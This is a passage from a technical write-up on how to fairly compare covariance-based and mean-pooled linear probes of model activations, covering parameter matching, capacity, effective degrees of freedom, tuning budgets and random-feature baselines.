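This breakdown is an inference from the total. A plain linear readout of M's 4,096 entries would need only 8,194 parameters for two outputs, and it could compute every function the factored head can.

The two-output mean-pooled linear probe has 5,122 parameters, and the covariance-based probe has about 67 times as many. *MAPS-ESMC-Probes* specifies that the final score should average two covariance-based probes trained from different random seeds, which doubles the ratio and brings the total to 688,900 parameters.

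The ratio depends heavily on the number of outputs. With c outputs and a plain readout, the counts are

mean-pooled linear probe: c(d + 1)
covariance-based probe: 2dk + c(k² + 1).

Each additional output adds d + 1 parameters to the linear probe and k² + 1 to the covariance-based probe. With d = 2,560, the covariance-based probe needs fewer parameters per additional output whenever k is 50 or below. Goodfire tested its method on 763 gene-function labels. With that many outputs and d = 2,560, a linear probe would have 1,954,043 parameters, and a covariance-based probe with k = 32 would have 945,915, about half as many. The covariance-based probe has far more parameters than the linear probe on tasks with one or two outputs, which include most detectors.

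### Ways to match the counts

The table shows five matches for d = 2,560.

| Match | Covariance-based probe | First-order comparison | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the covariance-based probe to one shared projection of width 1 | 2,562 | 2,561 | Do squares help without extra weights? |
| Add a hidden layer of 134 units after the mean | 344,450 | 343,444 | Is a flexible function of the mean enough? |
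| Apply the same hidden layer to each token, then average | 344,450 | 343,444 | Do products work better than other nonlinear functions? |
| Freeze a shared random projection of width 71 | 2,557 | 2,561 | Are products more useful than averages as fixed features? |
| Replace every token with μ and retrain | 344,450 | 344,450 | Does variation within the sequence help? |

The shrunken probe has a single output. Its score is b + a × (the average of (l·xₜ)²), with 2,560 weights in l, plus a and b. This can separate the two motif-and-loop sequences, because with l = (1, 1) the average square is 2 for sequence A and 1 for sequence B. But the average square is also 2 for a sequence with tokens (2, 0) and (0, 0), which has a strong motif and no loop. A probe that responds only to the combination needs the product of motif and loop, which requires at least two projections.

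If the shrunken probe beats the mean-pooled linear probe, extra weights cannot be the reason. If it loses, we learn little, because one direction may be too few for any quadratic score to work well. Oldfield and colleagues similarly found that polynomial classifiers on averaged activations did not reliably improve on linear probes when each term had a single direction, and they recommend at least about 32 directions per term.

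Parameter counts can also be matched by adding a hidden layer to the mean-pooled probe. The layer has 2,560 × 134 weights and 134 biases, and the two outputs add 270 parameters. If this probe closes the accuracy gap, the covariance-based probe's higher score did not depend on information that averaging discards. If a gap remains, the covariance-based probe may be using that information, or the two probes may differ in how well they train.

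Moving the hidden layer from after the average to before it doesn't change the parameter count, because every token passes through the same weights. This produces a size-matched version of the per-token network that Kramár and colleagues use.

With a frozen projection, only the readout is trained, so both probes are ordinary logistic regressions. Projecting to 71 dimensions gives the product probe 71 × 72 / 2 = 2,556 distinct products, against the linear probe's 2,560 averages. This matches training more closely than any other option in the table, but it puts the product probe at a disadvantage. A random projection to 71 dimensions keeps on average only 71/2,560, or 2.8%, of the squared length of any particular direction, so most of a motif or loop feature is lost before any multiplication. Using the 71 directions with the most variance would lose less and still require no labels. Either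 way, the linear probe uses all 2,560 dimensions and the product probe uses only 71. Giving both probes the same 71 dimensions would leave the linear one with 72 parameters, so the inputs and the parameter counts can't both be matched.

None of these matches accounts for how much computation each probe needs. For a sequence of 256 tokens, a covariance-based probe with k = 64 performs about 85 million multiplications and additions before its readout, because it projects every token. A hidden layer after the mean runs once per sequence, for a total of about one million. A developer who wants to monitor every message to a chatbot may care more about this difference than about the number of weights.

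### Some parameters add nothing

The score depends on L, W and R only through A = LWRᵀ, so many settings of them give exactly the same score. LW is a d × k matrix, like L, so a probe without W could use LW as its left projection and compute the same score. With one output, the k² readout weights therefore add no new functions, although they may make training easier.

Even without W, we can multiply L by any invertible k by k matrix and undo the change in R. This takes away another k² free numbers. The symmetry of C takes away more, because xᵀAx equals xᵀAᵀx, so only the sum A + Aᵀ affects the score. What remains, for k up to half of d, is

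2dk − k(2k − 1)

free numbers. For d = 2,560 and k = 64 this is 319,552, or 319,553 with the bias. (The matrix square root in ching-goodfire's probe breaks some of these equivalences, so the figure describes a probe of the same size without it.)

Only about 7% of the 344,450 parameters are therefore redundant. In the two-output linear probe, half are redundant, because its predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two outputs and 2,561 parameters could produce the same probabilities as its 5,122. Removing the redundancy from both probes raises the ratio of their parameter counts from 67 to 125.

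Redundancy grows with k. When k = d, the matrices L, W and R together have 19.7 million entries, but the symmetric matrix C has only 3.3 million distinct entries, so at least five sixths of the parameters are redundant.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) shows the same effect in a comparison of ways to pool the activations of frozen image models, whose tokens are image patches. AIM, an existing method, learns a matrix and several query vectors that together determine each patch's weight. Only their product affects the weights, so the paper's proposed method, EP, learns the product directly. With 12 queries, AIM has 1.95 million parameters and EP has 1.36 million. Both correctly label 75.1% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

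Oldfield and colleagues use one shared set of directions for each term of their polynomial, whereas the usual factorisation has a separate set for every factor in the product. By their formulas, a fifth-order polynomial with 64 directions on Gemma 3 27B has 1.38 million parameters in the shared version and 4.82 million in the usual one. The two performed about equally well. Matching a neural network to the larger version would have given it 3.5 times as many weights as matching it to the smaller one.

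### How many arbitrary labels each readout can fit

A probe's capacity is the number of different labellings of the training data that it can fit. For a linear readout of fixed features, there is an exact formula. Suppose that each of N sequences has n feature values, including a constant 1 for the bias, and that any n of these N vectors are linearly independent. There are 2ᴺ ways to give the sequences yes-or-no labels. Cover and Efron state that a known number of them, here called F(N, n), have a linear solution:

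F(N, n) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n−1) ].

For the four corners of a square, N = 4 and n = 3 (two coordinates and the constant), so F = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. There are 16 labellings, and the two that no straight line can separate put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

A linear readout can fit every labelling when N is at most n, and exactly half of them when N = 2n. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, accordingly put the capacity at two random patterns per adjustable weight. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes on the result, gives an approximation for large N, which rearranges to

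share of labellings = ½ × [1 + erf((2n − N) / √(2N))],

where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. The share falls steeply around N = 2n. A mean-pooled linear probe with 2,560 weights and a bias can fit 96% of all labellings of 5,000 sequences, 50% for 5,122 sequences, and 4% for 5,250.

| What the training adjusts | n | Number of sequences at which half of all labellings fit |
|---|---|---|
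| Readout of the mean | 2,561 | 5,122 |
| Readout of products from a frozen shared projection of width 71 | 2,557 | 5,114 |
| Readout of M, with L and R frozen at k = 64 | 4,097 | 8,194 |
| L, with R frozen at k = 64 | 161,825 | 323,650 |
| Readout of the whole of C | 3,278,081 | 6,556,162 |

The fourth row works because freezing R makes the score linear in L. The features are then the 2,560 × 64 entries of CR, and 2,016 of them are redundant because C is symmetric.

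When L and R train together, the features depend on the labels, so the formula no longer applies. The probe can still fit every labelling it could fit with R frozen, and a readout of the whole of C can fit every labelling the probe can. The probe's halfway point must therefore lie between 323,650 and about 6.6 million sequences.

The training sets for ching-goodfire's six probes range from 39,736 to 163,772 mutations. If the conditions of the theorem hold, a covariance-based probe of that size without a matrix square root could fit almost any random labelling of even the largest set. The mean-pooled linear probe could fit almost no random labellings of even the smallest set. High training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the covariance-based probe has learned anything about mutations.

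The theorem counts every labelling that some set of weights could fit, however large those weights are. Mutations of the same protein can have almost the same activations, and giving two of them opposite labels may require enormous weights. Regularised training would never reach such weights, so a probe's capacity in practice can be much lower than the formula gives.

### Effective degrees of freedom

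Regularisation discourages large weights. In ridge regression, for example, training minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Put the features in a matrix Z with one row per sequence, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the singular values of Z, which measure how strongly the data vary along different directions. The effective degrees of freedom are

df(λ) = s₁² / (s₁² + λ) + s₂² / (s₂² + λ) + …

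A direction counts for almost 1 if its variation is much larger than λ, and almost 0 if it is much smaller. With no penalty, the sum is the number of directions in which the data vary. For logistic regression, the same formula holds at the fitted solution if each row of Z is first multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability for that row.

Two hypothetical probes each have 2,560 features and a penalty of λ = 1. In the first, every squared singular value is 1, so each direction contributes 0.5 and the probe has 1,280 effective degrees of freedom. In the second, 60 squared singular values are 99 and the other 2,500 are 0.01, so the probe has 60 × 0.99 + 2,500 × 0.0099, or about 84, effective degrees of freedom. The first probe is about 15 times as flexible as the second, even though their parameter counts and penalties are the same.

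Second-order features tend to resemble the second case, because multiplication widens differences in scale. The product of two independent dimensions with zero mean has a variance equal to the product of their variances. If some dimensions have a variance of 100 and others a variance of 1, the products of different dimensions have variances of 10,000, 100 or 1. Averaging over independent tokens shrinks all these variances by the same factor. A value of λ that suits the averages may therefore suppress most of the products, and one that suits the products may leave the averages almost unregularised. Researchers should standardise the features or choose λ separately for each probe, and report df alongside the number of parameters.

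Weight decay also has a different effect when a weight is the product of two parameters. Suppose a linear probe has a weight w, and a covariance-based probe gets the corresponding weight a by multiplying an entry of L by an entry of R. Weight decay adds w² to the linear probe's penalty. To the other probe's penalty, it adds the sum of the squares of the two factors, which has a minimum of 2|a| for a given a. For a weight of 0.01, these penalties are 0.0001 and 0.02. The penalty on the factors pushes small weights all the way to zero. For whole matrices without a separate W, it favours a low-rank A, so the probe may use far fewer than 64 directions.

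A probe with trained projections needs a more general definition of degrees of freedom than the ridge formula. This definition adds up how much each training example's fitted value changes when its own label changes slightly. The sum equals df(λ) for ridge regression. For a covariance-based probe, one can estimate it by perturbing the labels slightly and retraining from the same initial weights.

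### Training and tuning stay unequal

Extra parameters can raise accuracy even when they add no new functions. In *Attention, Please!*, average pooling followed by a linear classifier labelled 66.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Adding a learned linear map with 768 inputs and 768 outputs before the classifier raised this to 68.0%. A linear map followed by a linear classifier is still a linear classifier, so the two probes can represent exactly the same decisions, and the difference of 1.3 points must come from training. One possible reason is that the study used a learning rate of 0.1 for all methods on ImageNet instead of tuning it for each one, because a search would have taken too much computation. On smaller datasets it tried rates from 0.1 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1.

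A covariance-based probe has two trained projections, which also multiply other trained weights, so it may benefit from the same effect. Its result also depends on when training stops, whereas a convex probe can train until it converges. Within a single run of the protein-mutation probe, ching-goodfire found that test AUROC varied by 0.0032 to 0.0155 over the 12 training epochs. Choosing an epoch on validation data, as ching-goodfire did, is legitimate, but it also regularises and tunes the probe. A fair comparison should allow the same choice for the mean-pooled probe.

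Averaging probes trained from two seeds is another advantage mainly available to non-convex probes. It raised the test AUROC by 0.0028 over one of the two probes alone. Two runs of a convex probe on the same data would produce the same weights, so averaging them would change nothing.

Tuning budgets often differ as well. Oldfield and colleagues tried 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and dropout rate (three values of each) for their polynomials and neural networks, but six regularisation strengths for the linear probe. They also trained each polynomial term for 50 epochs, so the four terms above the linear one received 200 epochs in total, compared with 50 for each competing network.

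A larger search raises the best validation score even when all settings are equally good. If noise in the validation score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 27 such settings would appear about 1.0 point better than average, and the best of six about 0.6. This apparent gain disappears on a separate test set. If the settings really differ, the larger search also finds better ones, and that advantage carries over to the test set.

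A better rule than giving both probes 27 settings is to extend each search until the best setting no longer lies at the edge of the range and further trials stop improving the validation score. A convex probe with one hyperparameter may need only a few settings, so equal numbers are not necessarily fair. Reporting the best score against the number of settings tried would let readers check whether each search went far enough.

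### Plot accuracy against the number of parameters

A single matched pair can mislead, because the result depends on the parameter count at which the probes are matched. A covariance-based probe might be less accurate than a mean-pooled probe at k = 1 but more accurate at k = 16. Plotting accuracy at several sizes avoids this problem. The following grid would give well-matched points for d = 2,560, with one output and a plain readout.

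| Projection width k | Covariance-based probe | Hidden units after the mean | Mean-pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,122 | 2 | 5,125 |
| 4 | 20,497 | 8 | 20,497 |
| 16 | 82,177 | 32 | 81,985 |
| 64 | 331,777 | 129 | 330,499 |

If the mean-pooled curve levels off below the covariance-based curve, adding parameters to the mean-pooled probe is unlikely to close the gap. If both curves rise together, most of the gain over a linear probe comes from size or nonlinearity.

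*Attention, Please!* plots more than a dozen pooling methods in this way, counting the parameters of both the pooling and the classifier. It marks the Pareto frontier, which consists of the methods that no other method beats on both size and accuracy. These are some of its results on ImageNet with one frozen image model. (The counts for average pooling and for the smallest version of EP are recalculated from the architecture, since the paper rounds them.)

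| Pooling | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all patches | 769,000 | 66.7% |
| Weighted average, one learned query | 769,769 | 71.7% |
| The same with a three-layer network to set the weights | 1,950,953 | 72.8% |
| EP, 48 queries, output one eighth as wide | about 208,000 | 70.3% |
| EP, 64 queries | under 1.4 million | 75.6% |

The probes in the first two rows are almost the same size. The second has only 769 more parameters, which let it give some patches more weight than others, and its accuracy is 5 points higher. Adding a further 1.2 million parameters to the same method raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. The fourth row is even stronger evidence that the pooling rule matters, because that probe scores 3.6 points higher than average pooling with about a quarter as many parameters, so its advantage can't be due to extra parameters.

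The study did not include second-order pooling, so these results do not show that it would do as well. The smaller probe was also possible only because there were 1,000 classes. With that many classes, most of a linear probe's parameters are in the classifier, so halving the width of the classifier's input nearly halves the total. With one output, a covariance-based probe can at best roughly match a linear probe's parameter count.

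Oldfield and colleagues ran a closer equivalent of the mean-pooled half of the grid. They matched neural networks to their polynomials at every order from one to five, choosing each network's width to bring its parameter count as close as possible to the polynomial's. The counts range from 5,377 to about 1.38 million. At the largest size, the polynomial and the single-layer network differ by 258 parameters. The F1 scores below are for detecting harmful prompts from layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, a later layer than in the earlier table.

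| Classifier on the mean | Trainable parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,377 | 86.86 |
| Bilinear | 344,129 | 87.82 |
| Network with exits after each layer | 1,381,918 | 87.76 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1,382,147 | 88.20 |
| Polynomial up to fifth order | 1,381,889 | 88.50 |

The three largest classifiers have nearly equal parameter counts, but their scores differ by up to 0.74 points, so architecture and training matter even at a fixed size. That difference is more than half of the 1.34 points separating the one-layer network from a linear probe 257 times smaller. The nonlinear classifiers scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than the linear probe using only mean-pooled inputs. If a covariance-based probe with a few hundred thousand parameters scored one point higher than a linear probe on this task, the second moment would not be needed to explain the gain.

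Both the polynomials and the networks also often failed to improve steadily with size, so reporting only one order could make either method look better. A useful plot therefore shows several seeds at each size, with no size selected using test scores.

### Vary the size of the training set as well

Whether a parameter count is large or small depends on the amount of training data. With few examples, a flexible probe may overfit and score below the linear one, but this disadvantage should shrink as examples are added. If the covariance-based probe's lead in accuracy then levels off above zero, the linear probe lacks either the information or the functions it needs, and more data will not help it. If the lead keeps shrinking towards zero, the covariance-based probe mostly needed fewer examples to learn something the linear probe can also express.

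The test AUROC of ching-goodfire's six protein-mutation probes stayed between 0.9442 and 0.9463 as the training set grew from about 40,000 to 164,000 mutations and the number of parameters per training example fell from 8.7 to 2.1. If overfitting were the main limit, AUROC should have risen, so it probably wasn't. But about 51% of the mutations in the original pool are harmful, compared with 27% in the enlarged one, and this difference could have hidden a benefit from the additional data. The comparison is also incomplete because there are no such measurements for a mean-pooled linear probe, although the activations and labels needed to make them are public.

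*Attention, Please!* measures how much EP closes the accuracy gap between linear probing and fine-tuning the whole model. EP closed 49.7% of the gap with the full training set, 71.5% with 10% of the images and 74.8% with 5%. This seems to go against the expectation that larger probes need more data. However, fine-tuning trains far more parameters than either probe and is likely to lose the most accuracy when data are scarce, so the percentage can rise even if EP's lead over linear probing does not. A plot of that lead in accuracy would be easier to interpret.

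How one shrinks the training set also matters. The 49,719 mutations in ching-goodfire's original pool come from only 1,922 proteins in 1,603 families. Removing half of the mutations at random would leave most families represented, so the probe would lose less than half of the information. Removing whole families shows more accurately how the probe's performance depends on the amount of training data. By that measure, the probe has about 215 parameters for every independent group of examples, a much less favorable ratio than 8.7 per mutation.

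## What does a random-feature expansion of equal size show?

Even with matched parameters, the two probes have different training problems, because only the covariance-based probe has to learn projections. A random-feature expansion removes this difference. It gives a probe as many features as the covariance-based probe, but computes them with a fixed random map, so training adjusts only the linear readout. If the expanded probe scores as high as the covariance-based probe, the learned projections don't explain the accuracy gap. The calculations below follow from the definitions unless a source is named.

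### Fixed random features with a trained readout

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) proposed random features to speed up kernel machines. These classifiers use a similarity function k(x, y), called the kernel, to compare each new example with the training examples, which becomes slow on large datasets. The method replaces these comparisons with D new features.

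1. Draw D random vectors ω and D random offsets b, each between 0 and 2π.
2. For each pair, compute cos(ω·x + b) and scale it by √(2/D).
3. Fit a linear classifier to the D features by ridge regression, leaving ω and b unchanged.

If the entries of ω come from a standard normal distribution, the dot product of two examples' features equals the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2) on average over the draws. The typical error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√D. On a dataset of 32,000 examples, 500 random vectors gave a test error of 14.9% in 9 seconds, while an exact kernel machine gave 15.1% in 7 minutes.

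The random functions need not approximate any particular kernel. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* allows any bounded nonlinear function with randomly drawn parameters. With m examples and K features, the test error exceeds that of the best function in a restricted class by an amount of order 1/√m + 1/√K. The class excludes functions that put large weights on features that the draw is unlikely to produce.

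Two probes that each train a linear readout on 4,096 fixed features have the same number of weights. Both fits are convex and can use the same software and penalty search. By Cover's formula, the probes can also fit the same number of labellings, provided neither set of features is redundant. Any difference in their scores must then come from the features.

The random-feature map has to be nonlinear. *Learning with SGD and Random Features* (2018) notes that without a nonlinearity, random features recover only the ordinary dot product. A readout of 4,096 random linear combinations of μ has 4,096 weights but is still a linear function of μ.

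In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) used this kind of baseline on text. They compared InferSent, a trained sentence encoder with 4,096 outputs, with simple combinations of pre-trained word vectors. Averaged over ten tasks (eight scored by accuracy and two by correlation, in percent), the 300-dimensional word vectors scored 79.9, a random projection of them to 4,096 dimensions scored 81.8, and InferSent scored 84.5. An untrained expansion of equal size therefore accounted for 2.0 of InferSent's 4.7-point lead. They concluded that the proper baseline for an encoder is a random one with as many dimensions. Their search also covered the pooling function and an optional nonlinearity, so size alone may not explain the 2.0 points.

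### Expanding before or after averaging

For a pooled probe, the most important choice is where to put the expansion. Let φ be one random nonlinear function. Researchers can apply it to the average, giving φ(μ), or apply it to every token and then average:

[φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(x_T)] / T.

The first version computes its features only from the mean. In the motif-and-loop example, sequences A and B have the same μ, so φ(μ) is the same for both, and no choice of φ or number of features can separate them.

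The second version can separate A from B. Take φ(x) = max(0, w·x), with w = (1, −1). The tokens of A, (1, 1) and (0, 0), both give 0, so their average is 0. The tokens of B, (1, 0) and (0, 1), give 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. This φ separates A from B only when the two entries of w have opposite signs, which happens in half of all draws from a symmetric distribution. For example, w = (1, 1) gives an average of 1 for both sequences.

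Wieting and Kiela apply their optional nonlinearity after pooling. With mean pooling, their baseline can therefore test whether a larger, nonlinear probe of the mean is enough, but not whether averaging discarded useful information.

A fair comparison of applying the random features before and after averaging should use the same random vectors in both cases. The two probes then have the same functions, number of features and training procedure, and differ only in this order.

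### What an average of features retains

Kernel mean embedding theory describes what a per-token expansion can recover. A kernel's features map each token to a new vector, and the average of these vectors is the sequence's embedding. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains which properties of the token distribution the embedding preserves for several kernels. The second row below follows from the definition of C.

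| Kernel | What the average retains |
|---|---|
| x·y | The mean |
| (x·y)² | The second moment |
| (x·y + 1)² | The mean and the second moment |
| Gaussian | The whole distribution of token vectors |

The mean-pooled linear probe uses the first kernel, and the covariance-based probe uses the second. The third kernel gives the joint probe, because adding 1 to x·y is the same as appending a constant 1 to both vectors. Polynomial kernels of higher degree retain more moments. According to *Semi-Parametric Uncertainty Bounds for Binary Classification* (2019), two distributions have the same embedding under a polynomial kernel of degree p exactly when their first p moments agree.

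The Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", meaning that two different distributions never have the same embedding. Its embedding loses only the order of the tokens. Rahimi and Recht's cosine features, averaged over tokens, approximate it. Suppose that the projections ω·x are normally distributed over a sequence's tokens, with mean m and standard deviation s. The average cosine is then close to

e^(−s²/2) cos(m + b),

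which depends on the spread of the tokens as well as their mean. With enough random vectors, such averages can also capture how dimensions vary together, because the spread along "motif plus loop" differs from the spread along "motif minus loop" when the two features coincide.

The guarantee applies to the full embedding, which has infinitely many dimensions, not to 4,096 random samples of it. It also doesn't ensure that a linear readout can learn the relevant difference from the available examples. A Gaussian expansion may therefore perform worse than the second moment even though the full embedding contains more information.

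### A random version of the second-order probe

To test products specifically, one can draw them at random too. Draw two independent vectors r and s whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and define the feature z(x) = (r·x)(s·x). For two tokens x and y, independence gives

E[z(x)z(y)] = E[(r·x)(r·y)] × E[(s·x)(s·y)].

In each factor, the products of different entries of the random vector average to 0 and the squares average to 1. Each factor therefore equals x·y, and the expected kernel is (x·y)².

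Now average the feature over a sequence with second moment C. The result is rᵀCs. For a second sequence with second moment C′, the expected product of the two averages is

E[(rᵀCs)(rᵀC′s)] = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ C′ᵢⱼ,

the entrywise inner product of the two matrices. The dot product of many such features, scaled by 1/√D, therefore approximates the comparison that a linear classifier on the whole of C would make, without anyone computing C.

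In the two-dimensional example, there are 16 equally likely choices of r and s. In four of them, the features of A and B are 2 and 1, or −2 and −1, so their product is 2. In the other 12, the product is 0. The average product is 4 × 2 / 16 = 0.5, which matches the entrywise inner product of the two second moments.

Kar and Karnick describe this construction in *Random Feature Maps for Dot Product Kernels* (2012). Their general method also picks the polynomial degree at random, but a second-order probe needs only degree two. *Improved Random Features for Dot Product Kernels* (2022) describes alternatives to the ±1 vectors, including Gaussian entries and structured matrices.

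Drawing 4,096 independent pairs of vectors gives 4,096 random products. So does freezing the covariance-based probe's own L and R at random values with k = 64 and taking all 64 × 64 products. The frozen version is closer to the learned probe, but its products reuse only 128 random vectors, so they are a much noisier sample. With normally distributed entries, the estimate of (x·x)² has a relative standard deviation of 4% for independent pairs and 25% for the frozen version.

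### The precedent in image recognition

*Compact Bilinear Pooling* used random products to shrink the second-order features of image networks. With 512 channels, it replaced the full matrix of 262,144 entries with 8,192 features. One of its two methods draws independent pairs of ±1 vectors, as above.

The other method, Tensor Sketch, avoids storing those vectors. It assigns each channel two random positions among the D features, each with its own random sign. The product of channels i and j is multiplied by the signs for i's first position and j's second, then assigned to the feature at the sum of those positions, wrapping around at D. Each feature is the sum of the signed products assigned to it. Fast Fourier transforms compute these sums without forming the individual products.

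The table gives error rates, in percent, for a linear classifier on features from a frozen network.

| Task and network | All 262,144 products | Tensor Sketch | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, larger network | 19.90 | 20.50 | 21.83 |
| Bird species, smaller network | 29.41 | 31.53 | 36.42 |
| Indoor scenes, larger network | 22.45 | 23.83 | 26.11 |
| Textures, larger network | 32.50 | 32.29 | 36.76 |

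Tensor Sketch came within about two points of the full matrix on every task, with 3% as many features. The random pairs lost 1.9 to 7.0 points. After further training of the whole image network, the larger network's error on bird species was 16.00% with either the full matrix or Tensor Sketch, and 16.14% with random pairs. But that training changed the representation, so these results don't show how the methods compare in probes on frozen activations.

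Another experiment compared Tensor Sketch with a method that used a shared projection to the directions of greatest variance and then took all products of the projected values. With 4,096 features, the projection had a width of 64, the same as in the protein-mutation probe. On bird species with the smaller network, this method's error was 41.3%, against 33.9% for Tensor Sketch, so random products of all the channels were more useful than all products of those 64 directions.

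Fewer features also helped when labels were scarce. With one training image per bird species, Tensor Sketch reached a mean average precision of 15.6%, compared with 12.7% for the full matrix. With 14 images per species, the scores were 54.3% and 53.9%.

These experiments had no mean-pooled arm, so they show how few random features can replace a second-order summary, but not whether the summary was needed. All the second-order variants also took a signed square root of each pooled feature and rescaled the resulting vector to length 1, which the probes discussed here don't do. The ratio of random features to matrix entries was also favourable, since a symmetric 512 × 512 matrix has 131,328 distinct entries and 8,192 is 6% of that. At d = 2,560, the same share would require about 205,000 features.

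### Five probes at d = 2,560

The following design separates the effects of where the expansion is applied, which nonlinearity it uses and whether its projections are learned. Every probe receives μ, so none loses the linear information in the mean. Each expansion has 4,096 features, the number of entries in M when k = 64.

| Probe | Features added to μ | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean alone | None | 2,561 |
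| Expanded mean | Random nonlinear functions of μ | 6,657 |
| Token features | Random nonlinear functions of each token, averaged | 6,657 |
| Random products | (r·x)(s·x) for each token, averaged | 6,657 |
| Learned products | The entries of M, with L and R trained | 334,337 |

The expanded mean needs two versions, one for each kind of per-token feature. The first applies the same cosines or other functions to μ that the token-features probe applies to x. The second uses (r·μ)(s·μ), with the same r and s as the random products. The second version is especially informative because subtracting (r·μ)(s·μ) from the averaged product leaves rᵀ(centred covariance)s, so any extra information in the random products must come from variation within the sequence.

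The learned products have the same number of features as the random ones, but 50 times as many trained weights. This difference is deliberate, because the last comparison measures what learning the projections adds. A version with L and R trained without labels, as Goodfire proposes, would be an intermediate case.

The invented AUROCs below illustrate four patterns.

| Pattern | Mean alone | Expanded mean | Token features | Random products | Learned products |
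|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is enough | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Any per-token nonlinearity is enough | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Products work better | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Learned projections are needed | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

If the expanded mean closes most of the gap, averaging kept the information that raised the score, but the mean-pooled linear probe needed a nonlinear function or more weights to use it. Oldfield and colleagues got only small gains from training nonlinear classifiers on averaged activations, which suggests that the expansion will not close most of the gap on every task, at least when the original gap is several points.

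In the second pattern, averaging discards something useful, but the result is not evidence for covariance in particular. The label may depend on a few tokens with unusually high activations or on co-occurrence, since general nonlinear functions can detect both. The permutation test can distinguish these explanations. For a developer who only wants a good detector, a simple fixed map before averaging would be enough.

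The third pattern is evidence for products over the other nonlinearity tried, but a poorly scaled cosine could also produce it. Random maps can differ greatly in accuracy on the same data. On a forest-cover dataset, Rahimi and Recht's cosine features had a test error of 11.6%, while another random map, which sorts examples into the cells of randomly placed grids, had 2.2%. Showing that products are better therefore requires testing several nonlinearities and several scales.

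The fourth pattern is the hardest to interpret. Learning may have found a few directions that random vectors almost never hit, or the extra 327,680 weights may have helped in some other way. A trained hidden layer on the mean, matched in size as in the previous section, can help distinguish these explanations. If it also reaches 0.89, the gain came from supervised learning of features rather than from the second moment.

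### Random draws, error peaks, penalties and scale

A probe's score can vary with the draw of the random map. Wieting and Kiela ran each random method with five seeds, and the standard deviation for their random projection to 4,096 dimensions ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 points across tasks. On the noisier tasks, a half-point accuracy gap from a single draw would be weak evidence of a real difference. Average scores can also hide disagreement between draws about individual examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) measures this for random-feature models as the sensitivity of predictions to the random weights, divided by the test error. Researchers should average the scores from separate draws, not the predictions, unless they also average several trained copies of the learned probe. Averaging predictions creates a larger ensemble, so the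 resulting score no longer describes a probe with 4,096 added features.

The number of features relative to the number of examples can cause a larger problem. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) reports a sharp peak in test error when the two are about equal. With as many weights as examples, unpenalised least squares can fit the training data exactly, noise included, but usually only by using enormous weights. For n examples and p normally distributed features, with p smaller than n − 1, the standard formula for the extra test error due to label noise is

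noise variance × p / (n − p − 1).

With 7,000 training sequences, the extra error is about 0.6 times the noise variance for the mean alone and about 19 times for any of the three random expansions. With 20,000 sequences, it is 0.15 times for the mean and 0.5 times for the expansions. On the smaller dataset, an expansion could therefore do much worse than the mean alone even if its features were informative.

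Logistic regression has its problem at a different point, because without a penalty its weights grow without limit as soon as a linear boundary separates the training classes. By Cover's count, half of all random labellings of 13,314 sequences are separable with 6,657 features, and real labels are usually easier to separate than random ones. A suitable penalty suppresses both effects, and plotting the score against the number of features would reveal any that remain. The plot will cross the peak if it extends far enough. An expansion with as many trained weights as the learned products would add 331,776 features, about twice the number of mutations in ching-goodfire's largest training set.

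Because the averages and the expanded features differ in scale, the weights on μ and the weights on the expansion should have separate penalties. The search should include a penalty on the expansion strong enough to remove its effect. Every expanded probe then includes the mean-only probe as a special case, so adding useless features does little harm to performance if the penalties are chosen well on validation data.

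Scale also affects what the random map can detect. Suppose one activation dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 2,559 have a standard deviation of 1. The large dimension then contributes 80% of the variance of a projection onto random ±1 weights, so thousands of random features would be near copies of each other. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* centres every input dimension and scales it to unit variance, and the same sampling distribution then worked on all the datasets tried. Rahimi and Recht suggest whitening, which also removes correlations between dimensions. Whitening can amplify directions that contain mostly noise, so it is worth comparing with simple rescaling. Researchers should apply the same choice to all five probes and fit it on the training tokens only.

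The length of ω in cosine features also needs tuning on validation data. If ω is too long, the projection varies too much within a sequence. By the formula above, a standard deviation of 1 multiplies the average cosine by 0.61, while a standard deviation of 3 multiplies it by 0.011. With 1,000 independent tokens, the average cosine varies by about 0.022 by chance, so noise would hide the signal in the second case. If ω is too short, the cosine is nearly linear over the range of the data and adds little to the mean.

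### A weak random baseline flatters the learned probe

Random features may fail because random sampling rarely produces the directions that matter, even when the same kind of feature would work with better directions. In that case, the gap between random and learned products makes the learned probe look more special than it is.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, showed how severe this can be. They studied targets of the form xᵀBx for inputs x with independent, normally distributed entries. The random features were nonlinear functions of w·x, with w drawn equally in all directions. As the input dimension d and the number of features grow in proportion, the share of the target's variance that remains unexplained approaches, for a large number of features per dimension,

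1 − (trace of B)² / (d × the sum of B's squared entries).

A product of two dimensions, such as motif times loop, has a B with nonzero entries only off the diagonal. Its trace is 0, so the random features do no better than always predicting the average. They do only slightly better on the square of a single direction, where the unexplained share is 99.96% at d = 2,560. Networks with trained directions do much better. When B has no negative eigenvalues, they find and fit its most important directions first.

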